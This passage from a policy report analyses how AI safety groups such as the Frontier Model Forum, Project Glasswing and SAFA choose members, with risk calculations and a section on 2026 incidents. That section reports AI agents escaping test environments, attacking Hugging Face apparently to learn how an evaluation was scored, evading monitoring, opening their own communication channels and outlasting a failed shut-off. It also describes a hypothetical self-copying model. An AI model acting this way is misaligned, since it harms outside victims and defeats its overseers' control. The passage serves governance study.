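A body open to every state may agree only on vague principles. Guey and colleagues accept this as a drawback of WAICO's open membership. The United States and China also disagree seriously. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Xi has called for open cooperation and warned that unequal access to AI could create new historical injustices. A text that both could sign might not require anyone to change what they do.

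Supporters of universal bodies can reply that many useful tasks need little agreement. Countries can share scientific evidence, train testers and name an official to receive warnings without agreeing on how to regulate AI. When they write standards, Bucknall and colleagues suggest specifying the result and leaving the method open. Governments could agree, for instance, that a model must not give working instructions for a biological weapon, while one country uses filters and another removes dangerous material from the training data. They would still need someone to test whether each method works, and most of them have no laboratory that can do this.

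This reply works less well for limits on the speed of AI development. UN members could outvote the United States on such a limit, as they did on the scientific panel, but the General Assembly cannot compel a company in California or Hangzhou to obey. Only the American and Chinese governments have direct authority over most of the developers, so both would still have to enforce a universal agreement at home.

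## The case for several overlapping groups, each built around one task

No single membership suits every safety measure, since a jailbreak warning and a limit on the pace of AI development need different participants. Some researchers conclude that each task should have its own group. A company such as Google might then belong to one group for jailbreak warnings, another for repairing software and another for emergencies, with different partners in each.

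### Governing by territory or by task

Political scientists have long debated this choice for local government. *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2003) describes two ways to divide authority. General-purpose jurisdictions, such as countries, states and counties, each handle many policies for everyone in a territory. They nest inside one another, so a person belongs to exactly one at each level, and they usually last for decades. Task-specific jurisdictions each do one job, such as supplying water or monitoring a river. They can cover areas of any size, their memberships overlap, and people create or dissolve them as needs change.

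Task-specific bodies are common in the United States, where the number of special districts nearly tripled from 12,340 in 1952 to 35,356 in 2002. Nine in ten of them provide a single service, such as fire protection. In the San Francisco Bay Area of the late 1970s, seven overlapping authorities were responsible for public transport, and the political scientist Donald Chisholm argued that the arrangement worked well. However, one of the seven was a regional commission that reviewed budgets and coordinated long-term planning.

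The main advantage of task-specific bodies is that each can cover the people its task affects, which applies Olson's principle to one task at a time. They are also easier to replace. Of the 1,063 intergovernmental organisations that existed in 1981, only 723 still existed a decade later, while about 400 new ones had appeared. That turnover could suit AI, because a group designed around one year's models may be out of date by the next. But when a group closes, its members may lose working relationships that took years to build.

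The main drawback of having several overlapping groups is that they are hard to coordinate. Hooghe and Marks cite a rule from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, that the effort of negotiating a solution rises exponentially with the number of parties. If each party can accept or reject a proposal, three parties can respond in eight combinations and ten parties in 1,024. Punishing a member that breaks an agreement is also harder in a large group than between two partners, who can respond in kind.

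General-purpose governments limit the need to coordinate by keeping their number small, while task-specific bodies do so by dividing the work so that one body's decisions hardly affect another's. Dividing the work this way suits AI only where one task can be done without relying on another. A group can agree on how testers should report uncertainty without knowing which companies have repaired a jailbreak. But a group that sets a limit on dangerous capabilities depends on whoever tests for them, because a weak test would let a model exceed the limit unnoticed.

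Hooghe and Marks see general-purpose governments and task-specific bodies as complementary. Task-specific bodies usually operate within a legal framework that governments provide, so the theory does not support replacing governments with these bodies.

### Many centres with clear boundaries

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as having many decision-making centres that were formally independent of one another. Political scientists now call this polycentric governance. Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that managed shared irrigation systems, fisheries and forests without relying on either private ownership or control by the state. She identified eight design principles that the long-lasting ones tended to follow, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI:

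- clear boundaries around both the resource and the people entitled to use it;
- rules that suit local conditions and match what members contribute to what they take;
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect;
- monitors who answer to the members;
- penalties that grow with the seriousness of the offence;
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes;
- freedom to organise without challenge from outside authorities;
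- for larger systems, several layers of organisation, one inside another.

Overlapping groups can still have clear boundaries, because the principle applies to each group separately. A company can belong to two groups if it knows which material belongs to each and who else may see it. Without such rules, a member could learn of a flaw through one group and pass it to another whose members have no need to know.

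Ostrom's original cases involved resources that people can use up, such as fish. In 2007 she and Charlotte Hess extended the theory to shared knowledge, as Garrido-Merchán explains. Using knowledge does not deplete it, but the labour available to check and maintain it is limited. When AI systems find software flaws, the scarce resource is the time of the people who must repair the flaws. A group that controls how many reports reach those people is therefore managing a commons in Ostrom's sense. Her principles can guide AI groups but are not proven to work for them, because they come from communities that often had generations to work out their rules.

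### One central body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared one central AI institution with many separate ones on six criteria, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

| Criterion | Which side it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One central body | The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that environmental treaties avoid trade measures |
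| Efficiency and participation | One central body | Hundreds of environmental agreements make it costly for poorer states to take part in them all |
| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months; from 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months |
| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
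| Forum shopping, or choosing the most convenient venue | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to venues that suited them, but campaigners also changed venue to get a landmine ban |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades |

The importance of each criterion depends on the task, even though the options seem evenly matched overall. Speed matters most for a warning about a working jailbreak, which favours a small separate group. Political power matters more for a minimum safety standard that companies would rather avoid. The tariff example also overstates the effect of the number of participants, because the later talks covered many more subjects.

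Concerns about lobbying can support either side. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, but a collection of smaller bodies favours organisations rich enough to send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues saw signs of this in 2020, when leading AI firms joined an expert group at the OECD but seemed to give less priority to UN meetings. Civil society groups, by contrast, may want to attend every meeting but cannot afford to.

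Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central institution could be valuable, but a badly designed one might be worse than many bodies. They recommended watching how the existing bodies developed before deciding. Their paper covers all of AI policy, including autonomous weapons and driverless vehicles. Frontier safety is a narrower field with fewer important actors, so designing a single body for it might be easier than their analysis suggests.

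### A registry of emergency plans

Emergencies show most clearly why developers need different partners for different tasks. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing harm and usually treat each hazard separately. Even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, and a failure may involve more than one hazard. For example, a cyberattack could disable a research laboratory's biosafety controls, or a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.

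If a model escapes in this way, the developer knows how it behaves, but a cloud company may control the servers it runs on. Hospitals and power companies have to keep their services running, and regulators may need to order others to act. Mengesha also includes civil society among the relevant actors. One of his scenarios is psychological harm to vulnerable people who use AI models for long periods, and charities and patient groups might well notice this harm before the developer does.

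His proposed registry would work in four steps:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, each with a specified harm.
2. The companies and agencies taking part file their plans in a standard format, which covers what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. The public authority that runs the registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
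4. Participants practise in drills, and the panel updates the scenarios with lessons from the drills and from real incidents.

Suppose the scenario is a model that has copied itself onto rented servers. The developer plans to have the cloud company shut down the affected data centre within an hour. The cloud company plans to take up to a day to check that such a request is genuine. A nearby hospital plans to rely on patient records stored in the same data centre. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but together they could leave the model running for a day or cut the hospital off from its records. Once the registry compares the plans, the developer and the cloud company can agree on a faster check, and the hospital can keep a copy of its records elsewhere.

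The scenarios could be public while the plans stay restricted, since a detailed plan might help an attacker. To encourage participation, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations might also deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act once their own trigger was met. That would require precise triggers, but a company with money at stake would have a reason to write vague ones.

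Mengesha recognises that organisations could file plans they are unable or unwilling to carry out. Such a plan could be worse than none, because others might rely on it. Drills would reveal some of these failures. The proposal is also incomplete because it does not list civil society groups among those that would file plans. These groups could still report early signs of harm or help write scenarios, but the registry would need to give them a way to do so.

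### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is a group that already chooses its members for a specific task. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access for defensive work rather than releasing the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but Anthropic did not name them.

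#### Who was chosen and who was left out

Anthropic chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of the software that attackers could target. In June it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements.

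Membership of Glasswing depends on an organisation's role, whether or not it develops AI, so a bank or a water supplier can qualify for it but not for the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to both groups and could share lessons between them, within each group's limits on sharing.

Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had too few places among the first members, and the June expansion added some. All eleven named partners are American. OpenAI and Meta are not among them, although either could be an unnamed participant. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

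Anthropic consulted its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government about the expansion, but it controlled access to its own model. It also had a commercial interest, since participants would pay for the model after using up to $100 million in free credits. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better place for this work. In October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join. This made entry more open, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

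Governments can also override a company's choice of members. The US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By late August, Anthropic was expanding defenders' access to Mythos 5, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

#### What was fixed

Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic announced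 the project.

By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The report does not give the total number repaired. Mozilla, which also tested the model, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version.

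Anthropic publishes fuller figures for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. The table compares figures that Openwall (2026), a software security project, copied from Anthropic's online dashboard in May with those Anthropic (2026) published there in November.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
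| Flaws that Anthropic knows are patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. These figures probably undercount repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some reports may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. The dashboard covers all Claude models and leaves out the partners' own code, so it cannot measure how well Glasswing worked as a group. It does show that Claude models find flaws much faster than open-source maintainers repair them.

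Glasswing's membership therefore suited finding flaws better than repairing them. Mozilla has staff who can change its own code, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at launch and, according to ThaiCERT, later created a $35 million fund for open-source developers. The fund consists of Claude credits, which can help maintainers write patches but do not pay for their time.

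### Gaps and conflicts between groups

Separate groups may each do their own job well and still work against one another. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which caused a problem for climate policy because they are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to agree to amend the treaty. AI groups could conflict in a similar way if one encouraged companies to give AI agents wide access to their networks to look for flaws, while another tried to restrict agents that might escape human control.

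Separate groups can also leave a problem unaddressed. Cihon and colleagues propose regular checks on whether AI bodies contradict one another, work together and act to fill gaps. They suggest surveying experts and using software to compare the bodies' documents, with an existing OECD or UN body reviewing the results.

These checks could identify a gap but could not make anyone fill it. The UN Environment Programme has this weakness because it cannot overrule environmental treaties when they overlap. A coordinator with power over every group would bring back the slowness and brittleness of a central institution. A narrower option is to let the coordinator only name a lead organisation for each serious scenario. The United States does something similar for critical infrastructure, where each sector has a lead agency that brings owners and operators together. The coordinator would need backing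 from a government, at least within its own country.

### Duplicated work and shared formats

Duplication is most harmful when several groups need the same people. VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's public list of findings, notes that researchers using AI sometimes report the same flaw separately. It also found 18 cases in which a flaw had a patch before Anthropic reported it. A volunteer may then spend hours on a problem that someone has already solved. But some duplication is useful, since two independent searches may find different flaws, and the other groups can continue working if one fails.

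Anthropic's list does not prevent duplicate reports. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets others check later that it has not changed the details. It keeps the name of the affected software secret until the disclosure period ends, so other researchers cannot use the hash to tell whether Anthropic already knows about a flaw. A trusted clearing house could compare confidential reports and send maintainers only one report per flaw. It would need very strong security because its files would be valuable to attackers.

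A shared incident format would reduce another kind of duplication, in which a company describes the same event differently to every group and regulator. Mengesha points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's common scale for nuclear incidents, which lets people in different countries understand a report quickly. AI incidents are harder to classify because one event may involve a cyberattack, a biological risk and a model acting outside its instructions. Mengesha therefore recommends making procedures compatible rather than identical.

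For a single software flaw, Anthropic's dashboard can display separate severity ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the software's maintainer. An incident report could likewise record what happened, when, and which systems it affected, with space for each group's own severity rating. Groups could then share the facts immediately even if they disagreed about how serious the event was.

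### Choosing the weakest forum

A company that can choose among several groups may join the least demanding one. Meta, for example, signed the voluntary White House Accord but neither the European code of practice nor the Paris Call. These choices show that a company can take part in AI safety efforts while avoiding the commitments it dislikes. They do not prove that Meta was looking for the easiest option, and it gave reasons for rejecting the code.

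The harm from a company choosing a weaker group depends on what the group shares. A company that joins a weak warning network mostly harms itself, because it will receive fewer useful warnings. Changing forums can help if the old one is deadlocked, as it did for the landmine ban. With minimum safety standards and limits on the pace of development, however, the company benefits from the weaker rule while other people bear the risk. Compatible formats cannot solve this problem, and a coordinator without legal authority can only draw attention to it. Governments would have to set the minimum by law, so that companies could choose among groups only for commitments that go further.

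## Who can harm whom, and which of them existing groups include

The four views of membership differ first on who can harm whom. A body made up of the few leading developers could include nearly everyone whose conduct matters if the danger comes mainly from them, but it would miss much of the problem if the danger also comes from companies that trail them. In either case, people outside the industry may bear the damage. This argument relied mostly on hypothetical cases until 2026, when AI agents broke into systems belonging to a software platform, two governments and several other organisations.

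### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case. METR, which investigated it independently, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages and files during a security evaluation, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

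OpenAI's agents also reached government systems. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a London law firm's summary of September's AI news, reports that one gained access in June to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public on 23 September. Within days, OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies. Its agents had also leaked users' images onto third-party websites.

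Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model had also put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code, and that 15 systems ran it. Google and Meta have also confirmed containment failures in tests by the same contractor, Irregular.

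Many more incidents never became news. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Many may have harmed nobody outside the company involved, since some involved agents evading monitoring or setting up their own communication channels. In a separate incident on 20 September, an automatic shut-off failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

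All four companies that confirmed containment failures belong to the Frontier Model Forum. That supports the case for a body of leading developers, because its members include the companies whose agents are known to have done damage. But known incidents come from companies that look for and disclose them. A developer with weak monitoring might not notice that its agent had escaped its test environment, and one under less public pressure might not disclose it. So the lack of similar reports about other developers is poor evidence that they are safer.

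### Victims, testers and hosts

Much of the harm fell on organisations outside the developers' groups. Hugging Face belongs to neither the Forum nor the White House Accord, although it signed the Paris Call four months after the attack. The maker of Artifactory, the software the agents exploited to reach Hugging Face, belongs to none of the three. The Australian government doesn't either, though Australia is part of the network of safety institutes. Other governments also want more influence. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI the day before Albanese spoke.

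No group could admit every potential victim, because almost any organisation with a computer online is one. Meserole expects AI to make the biggest difference to attacks on small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which have weak defences and outdated procedures. Skilled attackers may not have thought them worth the effort in the past, but automation reduces that effort. These organisations are also among the least able to send someone to meetings about AI safety. A town's water company needs a warning it can act on and someone to call when its systems behave strangely. A national cyber agency or the water industry's information-sharing centre could provide both.

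Testers have a stronger case for membership. A testing contractor that works for several developers can see the same failure at more than one of them. If a test goes wrong at one company, the contractor can correct its set-up for the others the same day, if its contracts let it use what it learned. Otherwise, a second developer may repeat the first one's mistake. Relying on one contractor also creates a shared risk, because a fault in its usual set-up could let several companies' models out of their test environments.

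Irregular is not a member of the Forum and did not sign the Accord or the Paris Call. SAFA, the planned standards authority, may give testers a larger role. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), SAFA's planners have considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, as scientific advisers, but had not yet approached everyone on their list. One adviser from a testing organisation would bring useful experience but would not oblige other testers to report a faulty set-up.

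Companies and projects that host software need fast warnings because a problem on their systems can spread widely. A break-in at Hugging Face or PyPI could affect companies that have no dealings with the developer whose agent caused it. Hosts can also limit the damage, for example by removing a malicious package before more people download it. They can do this without joining a developers' forum, as long as the developer knows whom to warn and warns them promptly.

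### How risk passes from one developer to another

Developers also change the risks that other developers create. The clearest sign is how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed models, which their developers keep on servers they control. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

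Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into a common type of network on 1 January. Its developer can watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. On these estimates, an open-weight model with similar ability will appear between May and August, and people who download it can remove its safeguards and use it unobserved. The leading developer's precautions therefore give defenders a few months to repair their systems. Many will need longer, judging by how few of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects have a known patch.

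These estimates summarise performance on sets of tests, so any particular skill could spread earlier or later than estimated. Open-weight developers may also prepare their models for well-known tests, and those models may do less well in real use. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which may put off some attackers, though they can rent it.

Developers behind the leaders may be catching up partly by distilling the leaders' models, a practice the Forum's members now share information about. Meserole notes that attackers have already carried out cyberattacks using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer accused of distilling American models. If the accusation is true, a member of a safety group can make an outsider's model more dangerous by building a better model of its own. A flaw that researchers find in one developer's model also often appears in other developers'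 models.

Which developers matter most therefore depends on how new the danger is. New capabilities usually appear first at the leading companies, so the Forum's members are the most likely to face a new kind of accident. After about six months, people can probably get the same capability from an open-weight model. The safeguards of the least careful open-weight developer may then matter more than those of any Forum member.

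### A calculation with six developers

An invented example shows how much risk a safety group can leave untouched. Three developers belong to the group, and each has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year. Three others are outside it, and each has a 5% chance. If an accident at one developer doesn't change the chance of an accident at another, the chance that all six avoid an accident is 0.99³ × 0.95³, or 83.2%, so the chance of at least one accident is 16.8%.

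| Change | Calculation | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.95³ | 16.8% |
| Members halve their risk to 0.5% | 1 − 0.995³ × 0.95³ | 15.5% |
| Members eliminate their risk | 1 − 1³ × 0.95³ | 14.3% |
| Outsiders reduce their risk to 4% | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.96³ | 14.2% |
| Outsiders halve their risk to 2.5% | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.975³ | 10.1% |

Halving the members' risk lowers the total by 1.3 percentage points, while halving the outsiders' risk lowers it by 6.7. Even eliminating the members' risk would lower the total slightly less than cutting the outsiders' risk by a fifth. A group of careful developers in this position could do more good by helping the outsiders than by improving its own safeguards further.

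That conclusion depends on the outsiders being more accident-prone, which nobody has measured for real developers. It also assumes that every accident is equally serious. Suppose an accident at a member does ten units of harm, because its models are more capable, and an accident at an outsider does one. The expected harm each year is then 3 × 1% × 10 = 0.30 units from the members and 3 × 5% × 1 = 0.15 units from the outsiders, so halving the members' risk prevents twice as much harm as halving the outsiders'. The benefits would be equal if a member's accident did five times as much harm as an outsider's.

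The least realistic assumption is that accidents are independent. Developers share contractors, software and training methods, so one fault can cause accidents at several of them. Shared causes make a year without any accident more likely, but they make it much more likely that several happen together. In an extreme case, a common fault causes accidents at all three outsiders in 5% of years, and in a fifth of those years it affects the three members as well. The chance of at least one accident in a year is only 5%, but the chance of six is 1%, compared with about one in eight billion if accidents were independent. A group that looked only at each member's separate risk would be unprepared for such a year, when every developer might need help from the same few specialists.

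The assumption also means that one developer's precautions have no effect on another's risk. If "accident" includes misuse, attackers who can no longer use the members' models may turn to the outsiders'. Suppose the members halve their risk and this shift raises each outsider's risk from 5% to 5.5%. The total risk would be 16.9%, slightly higher than at the start. But the outsiders could also become safer by adopting the members' methods.

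### Four rosters compared

The groups' membership lists show which developers they have left out. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, combines the results of many tests into an index of model capability. In September 2026 an Anthropic model led the index with 58 points, and OpenAI's best model had 53. The leading open-weight models were Chinese. Xiaomi reported that its own model scored 46 on the index, compared with 45 for Zhipu's and 44 for Moonshot AI's.

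The table adds other large developers, as well as Amazon, Mistral and Nvidia, whose place in these groups is less obvious. It uses the most recent list for each group. The Forum's members come from Meserole in June, the Paris Call's signatories from A Haber in November and the Accord's from CNA in December. The last column lists only SAFA's founders, because 李 reports that its planners had not settled how membership would work.

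| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Paris Call | SAFA founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | No |
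| Xiaomi | No | No | No | No |
| Zhipu | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI are in all four groups. Google did not sign the Paris Call, in which companies promised early warnings, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Meta and xAI did not sign it either, so three developers likely to discover serious problems have not made that promise.

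xAI has the weakest connection to the others of any large American developer. The Accord asks it to monitor its own models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to hack other systems. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document sets no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising compliance. It does not require xAI to tell Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. The companies did promise to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings could lead to such an exchange.

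Mistral is not in the American groups, so it does not receive their warnings, but it signed the Paris Call and is subject to the EU's AI Act. Nvidia matters to AI safety mainly as a chip supplier. The Accord makes little use of that position because its commitments concern how companies control AI models. The Chinese developers are in none of the four groups, though Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek signed a similar set in China.

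A company can belong to a group and still not share everything. Anthropic is in all four, yet it decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. Companies can also cooperate more closely outside these groups. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's commercial models without keeping each other's data.

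### Which gaps matter for which measures

Gaps in membership matter less for research methods and test results than for the other four kinds of measure. Xiaomi can use research methods once they are published, and SAFA's three founders are enough to start a common format for test results.

#### Warnings

A jailbreak warning is useful to a company that can repair its model. xAI and Mistral could both act on one, and the Forum could include them through its planned pilot with non-members. The case for sending working jailbreaks to open-weight developers is weaker, because they cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Leaving out the Chinese open-weight developers therefore does less harm here than the importance of their models suggests, although they would still benefit from a general description of the weakness.

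Other warnings must reach many organisations besides AI developers. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that, a few days earlier, Anthropic had announced a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems that encryption relies on. The agency and two other US government bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but urged organisations to move to newer encryption standards that should also resist quantum computers.

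Eight companies publicly supported the advice. Five of them belong to the Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), while Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle do not. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had received a briefing, but its chief executive said he could not yet give all the details. A small number of people received the sensitive findings, and everyone else got public advice they could follow without the details. A bank in Brazil or China can adopt the published standards even though it belongs to none of these groups. This approach works when a safe remedy already exists, but if defenders need the details to write a patch, someone has to give them access.

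#### Incident reports

Victims and hosts are the most important groups missing from incident reporting, because they may see the first evidence. Hugging Face could describe an attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source. A useful reporting system would therefore take reports from anyone and let investigators compare them with developers' records. It would also need to notify owners promptly when a developer discovers that its agent has broken into their systems.

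In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agreed that immediate results were urgently needed in incident reporting, among other areas. But neither Australia nor the United States signed it, though OpenAI's agents got into government systems in both countries. Since OpenAI did sign, it could apply the same reporting practices everywhere. It would still be free to decide what to tell a government that had not signed, beyond what that country's law required.

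#### Minimum standards

Gaps in membership matter more for a minimum level of safety because customers and attackers can choose a model whose developer ignores that minimum. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be included in SAFA's first round of evaluations, but that its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Waiting until then would avoid burdening companies whose models pose little danger.

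It would also leave SAFA little time. If SAFA sets the threshold at the level of today's best closed models and the lag stays at about four months, open-weight models will reach it before SAFA has been running for half a year. SAFA would need their developers to cooperate before releasing them. A later start might work for Meta, which can already take part in the Accord's meetings on standards. It is riskier for Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which so far have no formal link to SAFA or its founders' other groups.

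#### Limits on pace

The success of an agreement to slow down could depend on the developers outside it. The Accord includes five of the leading American developers, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that its promise of regular meetings might serve as the antitrust waiver that Dario Amodei wants. That would be a generous reading, since the Accord is voluntary. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the speed at which they improve. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations.

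Even a lawful agreement among the Accord's signatories would leave out the Chinese developers. If the American companies stopped improving their models for six months, open-weight developers that kept up their current speed would catch up in about four months by Epoch's estimate, or in four to seven months by the UK institute's estimate for cyber tasks. Those that learn from American models might slow down too, because they would have nothing new to copy. The rest could move ahead, and no group with American members would be in a position to ask them to stop.

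## Whether sharing a safety measure lowers the total risk

Adding a developer to a group lowers the total risk only if the developer uses what it learns to become safer. A careless developer might treat a shared safeguard as a reason to release models sooner. A hostile one might learn how close its rivals are and cut its own tests short to overtake them. In several formal models of these reactions, sharing can raise the total risk.

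### A safeguard shared between two developers

Suppose two developers each release one model a year. The leader has a 2% chance of a serious accident with each release, and the follower has a 10% chance. The leader then shares a safeguard that halves the follower's chance per release. If accidents are independent, the yearly totals are as follows.

| What happens | Calculation | Chance of at least one accident |
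|---|---|---|
| The leader shares nothing | 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 | 11.8% |
| The follower adopts the safeguard | 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 | 6.9% |
| The follower also releases twice as often | 1 − 0.98 × 0.95² | 11.6% |
| Both developers release twice as often | 1 − 0.98² × 0.95² | 13.3% |

Two releases with a 5% risk each are about as dangerous as one with a 10% risk, so the follower's extra release cancels nearly all the benefit. If the leader doubles its own releases to keep up, the total risk is higher than before it shared the measure. The calculation with six developers doesn't include this effect because it holds the number of releases fixed.

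Few followers would react so strongly, because a release schedule also depends on chips, staff and customers, and a filter against one jailbreak does not help anyone train the next model faster. A strong reaction is more likely when safety was the main obstacle to release, for example if the follower had built an agent but thought it too risky to sell.

### When a safeguard encourages risk

Better brakes can lead a driver to take corners faster, a response known as risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found the same response in a model of two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves its chance of winning but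 makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. At level 3 the technology is completely safe, which gives each state a reason to wait. A disaster reduces a state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces it by between 0 and 1, depending on how hostile the two states are.

In one of their examples, the harm from losing is set at 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is above about 20% for the most powerful version, both states can hold back from using it until it is safe. If it is below about 17%, they use it at every stage. A safety advance that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because the states start using a version they had avoided. A much larger advance would still reduce the overall risk.

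Hostile states are more willing to use the most powerful version even without a safeguard, so adding one is more likely to make them safer. A modest safety advance can do more good in the hands of a reckless rival than a cautious one. A group that admits only careful members would expect the opposite. Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider waiting until a safety advance is large enough to outweigh the extra use it encourages.

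The paper's other main result is that catching up makes a laggard less dangerous if it is hostile and capable enough to win by gambling, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. Catching up makes a laggard more dangerous if it is only moderately hostile, or was too far behind to have a chance of winning. The paper is a preliminary draft, but both main results also held with more racers.

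*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes last without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

Risk compensation is weaker in a newer model of AI companies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory puts all three out of business. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the race lasts 18 months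 and has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

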